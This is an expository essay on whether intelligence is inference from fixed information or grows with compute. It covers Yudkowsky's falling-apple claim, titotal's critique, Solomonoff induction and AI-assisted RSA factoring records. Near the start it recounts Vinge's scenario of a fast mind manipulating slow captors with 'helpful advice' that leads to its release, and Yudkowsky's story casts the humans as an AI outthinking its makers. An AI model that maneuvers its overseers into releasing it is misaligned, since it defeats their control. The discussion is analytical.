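# Intelligence as inference from fixed information versus intelligence that grows with time and compute

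## The two views and the terms they use

The two views differ on what part time plays in comparing the intelligence of two minds. The fixed-information view leaves time out and compares how much each mind can infer from the same information. The scaling view includes time because each step of inference takes time. On this view, what a mind can infer depends on how long it runs and how much computation it performs, so a system that thinks for longer can outperform people who have the same facts.

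The case for the fixed-information view rests on the limit to what any mind can infer from a given body of data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simple example. Someone mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence can tell from this whether the third is male or female, because the statement does not contain the answer. Every body of data has such a limit, or "maximum inference", and on the fixed-information view a more intelligent mind gets closer to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, relied on a similar view when he imagined a superintelligence that comes up with general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple. In a related definition, the AI researcher François Chollet measures a system's intelligence by what it learns relative to what it started with.

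The view also has a precursor in philosophy and economics, the ideal of perfect rationality. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. The definition does not account for the time the agent needs to work out what to do.

The scaling view looks strongest on problems whose answers can be checked. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) consider tasks that come with a verifier, a procedure that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. A system that lists every candidate answer and runs the verifier on each will eventually find a right one, if there is one. It could prove a theorem this way without any training in mathematics. The mathematician and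 novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) makes a less formal case for speed in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argues that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release.

### Two versions of the fixed-information view

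The view of intelligence as inference from fixed information does not specify how long a system may take to make its inferences, and the view changes considerably depending on how much time is allowed.

The information-only version fixes the facts and lets the system compute for any length of time. No real reasoner gets near the ceiling this sets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person who wants to check just 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. There would be about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations to check, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. The person has all the information needed but could never finish the computation. The scaling view is compatible with this version, because someone who believes in scaling can accept the information-only standard and add that systems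 score well on it by using compute.

The information-and-compute version fixes both information and compute. Russell and Subramanian call the corresponding ideal bounded optimality, which Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence*. A real machine has finite speed and memory, so it can run only a finite set of programs. The ideal is the program in that set that does best in the environments the designer cares about. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with a program that only has to get the right answer eventually. Such a chess program will choose the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Achille and Soatto reach a similar conclusion. With unlimited compute, a system can solve any checkable task by brute force without learning anything (they call such systems savants), so they want to measure intelligence by success per unit of time or compute.

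If intelligence is judged with both information and compute held fixed, a machine that overtakes a person by running a thousand times longer has gained ability but not intelligence. The two views disagree here, although part of the disagreement is only about which quantity to call intelligence. This version is also hard to apply in practice, because a brain and a data centre have no obvious common unit of compute. Bounded optimality defines the best program for a given machine, but it provides no way to equalise compute between the two.

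### Deduction, induction and abduction

People in this debate often speak of deducing a law of nature from a few observations; *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* itself has a phrase about information enough "to deduce gravity". Strictly speaking nobody can do that, however clever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) separates deduction from two other kinds of inference:

- Deduction draws out what the premises entail. If every shop in a street closes on Sundays, and the bakery is in that street, then the bakery closes on Sundays. True premises guarantee a true conclusion.
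- Induction generalises from instances or frequencies. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, then Louise very likely speaks both. She may still be one of the other 4 per cent.
- Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain an observation. Someone comes into the kitchen in the morning, finds a used plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton, and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped for a bite, but that explanation seems contrived.

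Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" for the step of judging which explanation is best. Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the term, meant the earlier step of coming up with the explanation, and his sense is the one that matters for arguments about machine discovery. He gave a schema for it: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. The encyclopedia's supplement, *Peirce on Abduction*, recounts Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that this schema cannot produce a new idea, because A already appears in the second premise and so someone must have thought of it beforehand.

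Extra compute affects each kind of inference differently. Deduction needs only compute. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms with no outside information. Induction depends mainly on the data, and thinking harder about a small sample does not enlarge it. Abduction needs both compute and data. A reasoner who has not thought of the true explanation can only pick what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". More thinking can produce more explanations, but the reasoner still needs evidence that favours one over the others.

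The discovery of Neptune required both a hypothesis and an observation. Astronomers already knew that Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed a new explanation, an unseen eighth planet, which had to be observed to confirm the hypothesis.

### Bits of evidence

Information theory measures how much uncertainty the evidence can resolve. If a reasoner gave an observation probability P, it carries log₂(1/P) bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when the reasoner considers both answers equally likely.

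Suppose that 1,024 hypotheses are equally likely and exactly one is true. Each can be labeled with a different ten-digit binary number. A perfect yes-or-no observation of one digit of the true hypothesis's label halves the number of remaining hypotheses, so observing all ten digits leaves only one. Nine observations cannot be enough, because nine yes-or-no answers form only 512 different patterns.

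The figure of ten assumes well-chosen questions. Asking "is it number 7?" almost always gets a "no" that removes a single hypothesis, and yields about 0.01 bits on average. In general, if "yes" has probability p, the answer rules out an expected 2p(1 − p) of the remaining probability, which is never more than half. A lucky guess can rule out more.

The observer needs more answers when some of them are wrong. If each answer is independently wrong one time in ten, it carries only about 0.53 bits, and the observer needs at least about 19 answers. If each is wrong one time in four, the minimum rises to about 53. If each is wrong half the time, the answers carry no information, however many the observer gets.

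Much also depends on the prior, the probability that a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A reasoner whose prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of one quarter needs two bits of evidence, where one with a neutral prior needs ten. The prior supplies the other eight bits, though to an onlooker the reasoner seems to make a brilliant inference from almost nothing.

This counting assumes a reasoner with unlimited compute, and Finzi and colleagues think that assumption makes the classical theory misleading for real systems. One of their examples is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of digits. A reasoner with unlimited compute could try every seed, find the one that fits and predict the rest of the string. But if good generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture, no efficient procedure can predict the next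 digit noticeably better than by guessing. On this account, computation can create information, in the sense of structure that a compute-bounded reasoner (one that can perform only a limited number of steps) could not previously use, but it still cannot reveal the sex of the third sibling.

### Compute before the problem and compute on the problem

Compute is the number of elementary operations that a system performs. Developers use training compute to build an AI model, and the finished model uses test-time compute to work on a problem. In an example from Achille and Soatto, a language model has to find the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. It recalls the rational root theorem, which narrows the possible rational zeros to 32 whole numbers. It tries a few, finds that 2 works, divides out the factor x − 2 and gets (x − 2)(x + 12)(x − 5), so the answer is 5. The model learned the theorem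 during training, but trying the candidates and dividing used test-time compute.

Training therefore does some work in advance that the model would otherwise have to do when given a problem. Achille and Soatto prove that, for an idealised solver with a verifier, each bit of algorithmic information that past data share with the solution can at best halve the search, so the greatest possible speed-up from n shared bits is a factor of 2^n.

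A trained model therefore draws on more than the problem statement when it reasons. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* extends this point with a thought experiment. Suppose that a network's random initial settings, by an almost impossible coincidence, exactly match those of a fully trained model. The network can do everything the trained model can without having learned anything. The author concludes that built-in assumptions and learned knowledge are the same kind of thing from different sources. That seems right for the purpose of comparison, since both are part of what the system starts with.

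Test-time compute can also be serial or parallel. In serial thinking, each step uses the result of the last. In parallel thinking, many separate attempts run side by side, and something, ideally a verifier, picks out the good ones. A hundred independent attempts that each have a 1 per cent chance of success will produce at least one success about 63 per cent of the time, but running more attempts doesn't help if each has no chance of success.

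*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares a single fast mind with a group of ordinary ones on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once are only a bit quicker than one. The guide suggests that a single fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, since it can do the group's jobs one after another and spends less effort on communication. Groups still have an advantage in information when their members know different things.

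### What a fair comparison has to state

A claim that a machine out-thought people, or failed to, means little until someone has filled in four items:

- the starting information, which is everything a system has before it begins: built-in assumptions, what it learned earlier, and the problem statement;
- the new evidence that reaches it while it works;
- the compute, with training and test-time compute counted separately;
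- the actions allowed, such as running experiments, using tools or looking things up.

The last item is easy to forget because actions change the other three. An experiment adds evidence, a calculator reduces the compute needed, and a look-up can supply results other people have already worked out. The sibling puzzle is unsolvable as stated, but a solver who is allowed to look at the speaker's family photographs could solve it in a minute.

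### Speed, quality and the dog

In his chapter, Bostrom describes three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence is made of many smaller minds working together. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the others, so all three could reach the same capabilities in the end, even though they differ in what they can do directly.

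Vinge had made a similar distinction in 1993, and he was less confident that speed would be enough to bridge the gap. He called fast human-level thinking "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living". The question is awkward for a simple version of the scaling view. The dog can see the same falling objects and night sky as its owner, and by stipulation it has plenty of time. If it still never arrives at an idea about gravity, it must lack something other than observations or time.

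Defenders of scaling reply with an argument from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper roughly qualifies, since they can carry out a program's steps by hand. So it seems that more time can make up for any difference in quality between universal machines, as long as the slower one has the right program.

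Having the program is the hard part. Nothing in the reply explains how a machine that lacks it would come by it. There is a general method, which Achille and Soatto trace to the theorists Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff: a universal solver that can find a checkable solution with no program made for the task. If the best special-purpose program A is ℓ(A) bits long and needs time T_A, the universal solver needs at most

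T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A.

The factor depends only on the length of the program, but it is very large even for short programs. For a program of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it is roughly 10³⁰. A task that the right program finishes in one second could therefore take the universal solver up to 4 × 10²² years, about three trillion times the age of the universe. Vinge's millionfold speed-up hardly helps. Because a million is about 2²⁰, a search that runs a million times faster can cover programs only twenty bits longer in the same time.

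Blind search is the worst case, but people reuse pieces of programs that have worked before, which is how Solomonoff thought learning would shrink the factor. In the idealised setting, twenty bits of relevant knowledge can save as much time as the millionfold faster clock. Achille and Soatto concede that this setting is narrow, since most real problems lack a perfect verifier and also require learning from data. Still, the comparison suggests that the dog is missing relevant knowledge. Vinge allowed, in a parenthesis, that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it at high speed, "we might see something different".

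## Three frames of a falling apple: what evidence alone can settle

In an argument partway through his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind that reasons superbly but sees the world only through a webcam. Vinge's dog has the opposite problem, with plenty of time but too little knowledge to use it. Yudkowsky claimed that by the third frame of a falling apple, the mind would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that mass curves space and time. It would be directly considering the theory but not necessarily believing it, since general relativity was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He thought one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

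### Ten years on each frame

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars scattered around the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one every second, always by a factor of exactly 256. The changes are evenly timed only when seen from Earth. Scientists read the sequence as ones and zeros. It forms a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell, or 4,194,304 bits, and takes about a month and a half to arrive. A second grid comes after a ten-year pause, and a third after another ten years.

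After years of study, two theories of the first grid remain. One holds that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other that it encodes a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The researchers know that an elaborate model can fit any data after the fact, so they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The students reinvent both theories and find nothing better. When the second grid arrives, its first 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, rule out the automaton theory.

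That episode seems more instructive than the apple. The best minds on the planet produced two theories in ten years of thought but could not choose between them until they received 128 bits of new evidence. Those bits were decisive only because people had already worked out what each theory implied. The pattern repeats with the later grids. Physicists write elegant equations of motion after the second grid, then have to make major revisions after the third, which is the first to contain information about acceleration. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

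Supporters of the fixed-information view can point out how far the characters get on so few pictures, while supporters of the scaling view can point to the amount of work involved. Even if only a million people worked on the problem full-time, they would put ten million person-years into each frame. Yudkowsky himself writes that our own civilisation would also think of general relativity if it had ten years for each frame of the apple.

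The ending makes the role of speed explicit. The humans turn out to stand for an AI, and the senders for its makers, who live so slowly that three of their days last half a billion human years. At that ratio, about 60 billion to one, the ten years between grids last about five milliseconds for the senders. They would see the humans work out the physics of the senders' world from three pictures sent within about a hundredth of a second, although the work takes more than twenty years on Earth.

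The characters also start with a great deal of knowledge. One reader, commenting on *That Alien Message*, noted that they use thousands of years of established science as well as the grids. Another argued that Einstein's mind could work only because a lifetime of rich experience had formed it, and that nobody could build such a mind from the frames alone. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by arguing that mathematicians would have invented calculus and vector spaces even in a world with no accelerating billiard balls. That seems right, since mathematics needs only deduction, but deduction doesn't give the characters their practice in guessing which mathematics a physical world is likely to use.

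### The ideal reasoner behind the claim

A Bayesian reasoner updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rule does not specify the priors, so Yudkowsky takes them from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

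Solomonoff's reasoner treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the source of its data. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. When data arrive, the reasoner discards every program whose output does not begin with them. If the data so far are the string x, the surviving weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

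The predictions of the surviving programs are then combined in proportion to the programs' weights. Suppose only three programs survive, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1, so the shortest has 78 per cent of the total weight, the next 20 per cent and the longest 2 per cent. No real machine can carry out the full procedure, because there are infinitely many programs, some run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify all of those.

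Yudkowsky uses this ideal to answer the objection that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. He agrees, but thinks the limit lies far above anything the characters in his story achieve. He lists two restrictions besides the cap of one half on what a single bit can be expected to rule out. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with across the worlds the reasoner thinks probable.

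A commenter on the story gave a simple example of how much more data a reasoner needs when it falls short of the ideal. One reasoner eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses each day and another eliminates only a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first needs 30 days and the second about 72. (The commenter gave 20 and 49, which roughly fit a million hypotheses.) In this example, better inference reduces the data needed by a fixed factor of about 2.4. But this assumes that every day's data bear on the question. If the data are irrelevant, the better reasoner has no advantage, because neither can eliminate any hypotheses.

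Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), turned a similar weighting into a score for intelligence itself. They imagine an agent that acts in an environment and collects rewards. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here π is the agent, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple environments therefore count the most. The formula does not penalize compute. The environment waits for each move, so an agent that thinks for a billion years before moving gets the same score as one that makes the same move immediately. The formula therefore expresses the information-only version of the fixed-information view. Unlike Yudkowsky's agent, Legg and Hutter's can act, so in a suitable environment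 it could pick up the apple and drop it again.

### What three positions can show

Suppose that the webcam records the height of one point on the apple at three equally spaced moments. If the acceleration is constant, the height follows

y = a + bt + ct²,

where a gives the starting height, b the starting speed and c half the acceleration. The reasoner has three unknown numbers and three measurements, so there is always exactly one solution. The apple could have fallen, hovered or shot upwards, and some parabola would still pass through all three points. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the acceleration is constant. A fourth frame can provide a test, because constant acceleration requires

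y₄ = y₁ − 3y₂ + 3y₃,

and most other kinds of motion would break this rule. The story has this right. Its physicists learn about acceleration from the third grid, and only after the fourth do they conclude that changes in acceleration are unimportant.

Three frames are enough to estimate the acceleration if the reasoner assumes that it is constant. At 30 frames a second, an apple released from rest at the first frame has fallen 5.44 millimetres by the second and 21.78 by the third. It falls 10.9 millimetres further in the second interval than in the first, which gives an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. If the camera rounds each position to the nearest millimetre, the estimate could be off by up to 18 per cent either way. The apple's other pixels help reduce this error, but they don't provide a measurement at a fourth moment.

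A summary on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, makes a milder version of the claim. The summary, reprinted in *SEQ RERUN: That Alien Message* (2012), credits a huge team of physicists and cryptographers with deducing "principles on the order of Galilean gravity" from one or two frames. It compares this to the first person to see an apple fall realising at once that its acceleration is constant. Even this is too strong as a statement about motion, since two positions give an average speed but no acceleration. A still picture of bent grass might suggest a steady downward pull, but the reasoner would have to get the law from another source.

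General relativity faces a further problem. For any two theories A and B, Bayes's rule gives

odds of A against B after the frames = odds before × P(frames given A) / P(frames given B).

If A and B predict the frames equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. On Solomonoff's weighting, a theory whose program is k bits longer starts at odds of 2^−k. For k = 20 that is about one in a million, and for k = 100 about one in 10³⁰. More time to think about the frames would not change these odds for an ideal reasoner. A compute-bounded reasoner might change its estimate if it found a shorter way to write the longer theory, or noticed that the two theories disagree about something in the picture after all. It would then be correcting an earlier mistake, and the correct odds would stay the same.

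Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost exactly the same motion for a falling apple. Relativistic effects at the Earth's surface are roughly one part in a billion, which over a fall of two centimetres is less than the width of an atom.

### Two apples and a breeze

The fullest criticism of the claim is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. He grants that, given two pictures of a slightly rotated apple, a superintelligence could notice that points near the middle of the red patch have moved further than those near the edge, and that markings have vanished on one side while new ones have appeared on the other. It could reasonably infer from this that the apple is a solid object turning in three dimensions. A third picture would let it consider acceleration. But he argues that the gains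 shrink fast, because each new frame mostly repeats the last. He gives the example of two cameras in a pitch-black room with their lens caps on, where a 400-megapixel camera records far more bits than a Game Boy camera but hardly any more information.

titotal's main objection is that an apple falling in front of a webcam is poor evidence even for Newton's law of gravitation, which holds that all masses attract one another. A reasoner that watches two apples fall side by side sees them accelerate downwards together, but the attraction between them is far too weak to see. titotal calculates it for two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, but makes an arithmetic error, apparently because he forgot to divide the force by the mass of the apple.

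| Quantity | titotal's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in ten seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide, with no other forces | 5 days | about 30 hours |

His conclusion holds despite the error, because a movement of 1.3 nanometres is still nearly a million times smaller than a one-millimetre pixel. He also estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between the two apples.

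Averaging many clips would not be a practical way to remove the noise. Even if each ten-second clip located the apples to within a millimetre, and the errors were perfectly random, it would take about 180,000 years of footage for the average error to shrink to the size of the effect. Wind is also not perfectly random. As titotal points out, two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, which might itself draw them slightly together, and no amount of footage would separate that pull from gravity. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he had to design an experiment for it, with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

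The frames fit many other theories. titotal suggests that the ground might exert a constant force on everything, some unseen property like electric charge might pull objects down, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. (The last could at least give a reasoner the idea of general relativity, since Einstein started from the similarity between gravity and acceleration.) The Newtonian explanation needs an object outside the picture that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it, and titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler theories, counts heavily against this.

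That last step is weaker than the rest. Solomonoff's weighting penalises long descriptions, but a huge mass can have a short one, such as "ten to the power of 25". Once the reasoner has thought of attraction between masses, a large mass below the picture is an obvious thing to try. The theory still gets less weight than a plain rule that everything accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, because the rule is shorter and fits just as well. But the difference comes from the bits needed to state the theory's extra parts, and the planet's size adds few of them.

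To choose general relativity over Newton, a reasoner needs observations for which the two theories make different predictions. titotal names two: the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the sun, and the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which he says differs from Newton's prediction by 38 arcseconds a century. That was Leverrier's original estimate from 1859, which later astronomers raised to the usual figure of 43. Leverrier proposed an unseen planet to explain the discrepancy, as he had with Neptune, but this time there was none. The discrepancy is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, and astronomers needed telescopes and generations of careful records to establish it.

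### What else is in the picture

Defenders of the claim answer that the apple's motion is only a small part of what a picture contains. One commenter on *That Alien Message* listed what a video of a falling rock might reveal: the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the rock's chemical composition, the camera's structure, the nature of the light source, and that the camera's makers see in three colours. Another replied that the camera might be too coarse to show air resistance, that three colour channels do not preserve a spectrum, and that nobody can recognise a mineral without already knowing about minerals. A third built a long chain of inferences from droplets, heat ripples and the colour of the sky to quantum mechanics and, more tentatively, general relativity. The chain is ingenious, but this commenter was a physics undergraduate who knew where it had to end. A reasoner without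 that knowledge would have many plausible inferences to choose from at each step.

A deeper reply is that the apple's existence is itself evidence. Apples depend on chemistry, chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, and a purely Newtonian world would probably contain no apples. A reasoner that knew which laws of physics lead to fruit, grass and people with webcams could rule out most of the alternatives without measuring any motion. Yudkowsky describes something close to this as the theoretical limit. He imagines someone with infinite computing power who simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those that contain the observed message. That person could use even the faintest correlation between the message and the rest of the world.

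titotal set a trap for this argument. He had asked his readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and he revealed near the end that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that extracted general relativity from them would have extracted something that was not in the code. One of his readers added that a cartoon would be worse still, since an animator need not follow any physics at all. The trap is good but not perfect. Somebody had to make the pictures, presumably after seeing real apples, and that person lived in a universe with physics that allows people and computers. So the pictures may still be faint evidence about the artist's world, though they are no evidence that the apple in the picture obeys its laws.

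The argument from the existence of apples may well hold for Solomonoff's reasoner, but the inference would take far too much computation for any machine that someone could build. Even if the laws of physics fit into a program of 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length, and the machine would have to run a universe for each one long enough for fruit to appear. It would also need to specify where in that universe the webcam is, which could easily take more bits than the laws themselves. A real superintelligence would use shortcuts, but these depend on relevant knowledge that has to come from somewhere other than the three frames.

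A commenter on the story proposed giving pictures like these to a limited version of Solomonoff induction that can run on a real computer, to see whether it would produce anything resembling modern physics. He expected that it would not. Someone replied that any AI capable of passing this test would already be dangerous. He thought this missed the point, since he was asking only about the limited version.

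### Inventing a theory and having reason to believe it

titotal is careful to state which claim he is attacking. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass. He admits that the passage could mean only that the reasoner would come up with the equations, as mathematicians come up with geometries that nobody needs yet. He does not find that interesting, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations.

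Yudkowsky is right if inventing a theory means only having it as a candidate, but then the apple is unnecessary. Solomonoff's reasoner has every computable theory as a candidate before the first frame arrives. The point has some force even for more ordinary minds, since, as Yudkowsky notes, Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it.

The three frames do not favour general relativity over Newton's theory, and a constant downward acceleration explains them more simply than either. Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Einstein's Speed* (2008), describes how other evidence could favour general relativity. He imagines physicists who keep Newton's gravity and add an unexplained correction for Mercury, then more for other astronomical observations, while precise clocks in aeroplanes run slightly faster than they should. Each correction makes the patched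 theory longer, until general relativity is the shorter of the two. If general relativity starts 100 bits behind, ten independent observations that each favour it by ten bits would make the two equal. Newton's theory needs no correction to fit three frames of a falling apple, so the frames do not narrow the gap.

Yudkowsky's phrase "under direct consideration" suggests an intermediate claim, that a reasoner able to attend to a limited number of theories would choose general relativity as one of them. That depends on how simple the theory looks to the reasoner, and some of titotal's readers argued that it could look very simple. Einstein's field equations fit on one line for anyone who already has the mathematics of curved space. Newton's law seems shorter to us partly because we take flat space for granted and don't count the symbols needed to describe it. These readers also pointed out that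 Solomonoff's weighting depends on the length of a law and not on the work of calculating with it, which is much harder in general relativity.

The reply is fair, but it makes the outcome depend on the programming language that Solomonoff's weighting uses to measure the length of theories. A theory that is short in one language may be long in another. The difference is never more than the length of a program that translates between the two, so enough relevant data eventually outweighs it. Three frames contain millions of bits, but hardly any bear on the choice between Newton and Einstein. With so little relevant data, a translation program of a few hundred bits is enough to move general relativity from near the top of the list to a position no finite reasoner would reach. If a superintelligence were considering the theory by the third frame, it would be almost entirely because of the information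 it started with.

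## Factoring a number: when the answer is already in the information given

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to make it, and every whole number above 1 has exactly one such set of primes. Anyone who has the number therefore has all the information needed to find the answer, which was far from true of the falling apple. A solver who follows a sound method but hasn't found the answer yet needs only more computation.

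### Two ways to factor 8051

The simplest method, trial division, divides the number by 2, 3, 5 and each further prime until one goes in exactly. If 8051 has factors, one of them must be below its square root, about 89.7, so there are 24 primes to try. The first 22 fail, but the 23rd, 83, goes in 97 times, so 8051 = 83 × 97.

Pierre de Fermat's method factors a number by writing it as a difference of two squares, because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). To factor 8051, the solver starts with 90, the first whole number above √8051, and subtracts 8051 from 90². The result is 8100 − 8051 = 49, which is 7². The first step therefore gives the factors, 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97.

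Here, a better method replaced 22 steps without using any more information about 8051. But Fermat's method is fast only when the two factors are close together. For 8049, which is 3 × 2683, trial division succeeds at the second prime, while Fermat's method starts at 90 and doesn't succeed until it reaches 1343, on its 1,254th attempt. Someone choosing between the methods doesn't yet know whether the factors are close together.

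Modern methods do better by combining failed attempts. Take 1649, whose square root is just under 41:

- 41² − 1649 = 32
- 42² − 1649 = 115
- 43² − 1649 = 200

None of these is a square, and Fermat's method would need 17 attempts to find one. But 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1649. The difference 41 × 43 − 80 is 1683, and the largest number that divides both 1683 and 1649 is 17. This gives 1649 = 17 × 97 after three attempts. Lawrence's *quadratic sieve* describes the general method, which is to choose a set of small primes (the factor base), find results like 32 and 200 that factor completely into those primes ("relations"), and solve a binary matrix to find a combination whose product is a square.

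### What the largest factorisations cost

The RSA cryptosystem, which protects much of the world's private data, relies on large numbers being hard to factor. In 1991 its makers published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes. A French and American team factored one of them, RSA-250, in 2020. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the computation took 2,700 core-years (a core is one processing unit of an ordinary chip) on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. Trial division would have required testing about 10¹²² primes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

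The record stood until September 2026, when it fell twice. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, dates the factorisation of RSA-260 by Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, to 3 September. Later that month Stephen Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, announced the factors of a still larger number, RSA-896. The costs come from a Slovak-language report, Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, and from a Polish newspaper article, Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*. (The names are confusing because some count decimal digits and others binary ones.)

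| Number | Binary digits | Date | Compute | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years | a few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years | about two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years | 10 days |

A GPU is a chip that performs thousands of operations at once, so a GPU-year involves far more arithmetic than a core-year, and the table doesn't show how much the total arithmetic changed. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, said he expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation.

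Neither of the new records used a new algorithm. Lu used the general number field sieve, a more complex method developed from the one that factored 1649 above. Root.cz reports that he collected about 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and solved a matrix with 656 million rows. Collecting relations took 3,813 of the roughly 4,900 GPU-days. Cognition's AI coding agents helped him rewrite and tune the software for GPUs, and he estimates that this work made the collecting stage about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known figure. Anthropic's model Claude helped Weis move the same open-source software to GPUs. So the AI systems helped engineer a known method better, which also reduces the time needed.

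Before Lu described his method, Scientific American guessed that he had picked primes at random and tested each one. That would have been hopeless, since there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes of the right length. Checking his answer is much easier. Cook's *New RSA number factored* prints both 130-digit factors, and a patient person could multiply them by hand in a few days, with 16,900 single-digit multiplications plus the additions.

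Once the factors of RSA-260 were published, anyone could look them up instead of computing them. A language model trained on a page like Cook's could give the factors without doing any arithmetic, and its answer would look the same as one that took 13.5 GPU-years to compute. Readers could tell the difference only if they knew what information the model started with.

### Nobody knows how much compute factoring needs

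The compute needed to factor a number depends on the best known method. Cook estimates that a 2,048-bit RSA key, the minimum size now recommended, would take about ten billion times more effort to factor than RSA-260. At Lu's rate, that is about 135 billion GPU-years. But Cook notes that the estimate assumes no better algorithm. Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow or deduced the minimum compute it needs, though that minimum is itself a mathematical fact.

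A recent claim concerns what mathematicians can guarantee. They describe the running time of factoring algorithms with the expression

L[a, c] = exp(c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1 − a)),

where N is the number to factor. A smaller a means that the time grows more slowly as N gets larger. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved a bound of L[1/2, 1] in 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a Google system of AI agents, has produced a claimed proof of L[1/3, 105]. Experts have yet to examine it. The number field sieve already seems to run at the exponent 1/3, but the case for this rests on unproved assumptions.

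Even if the proof is right, the new bound has such a large constant that, ignoring smaller terms, it drops below the old one only when N has about 60 trillion binary digits. A better bound can therefore leave the amount of computation needed for every practical problem unchanged.

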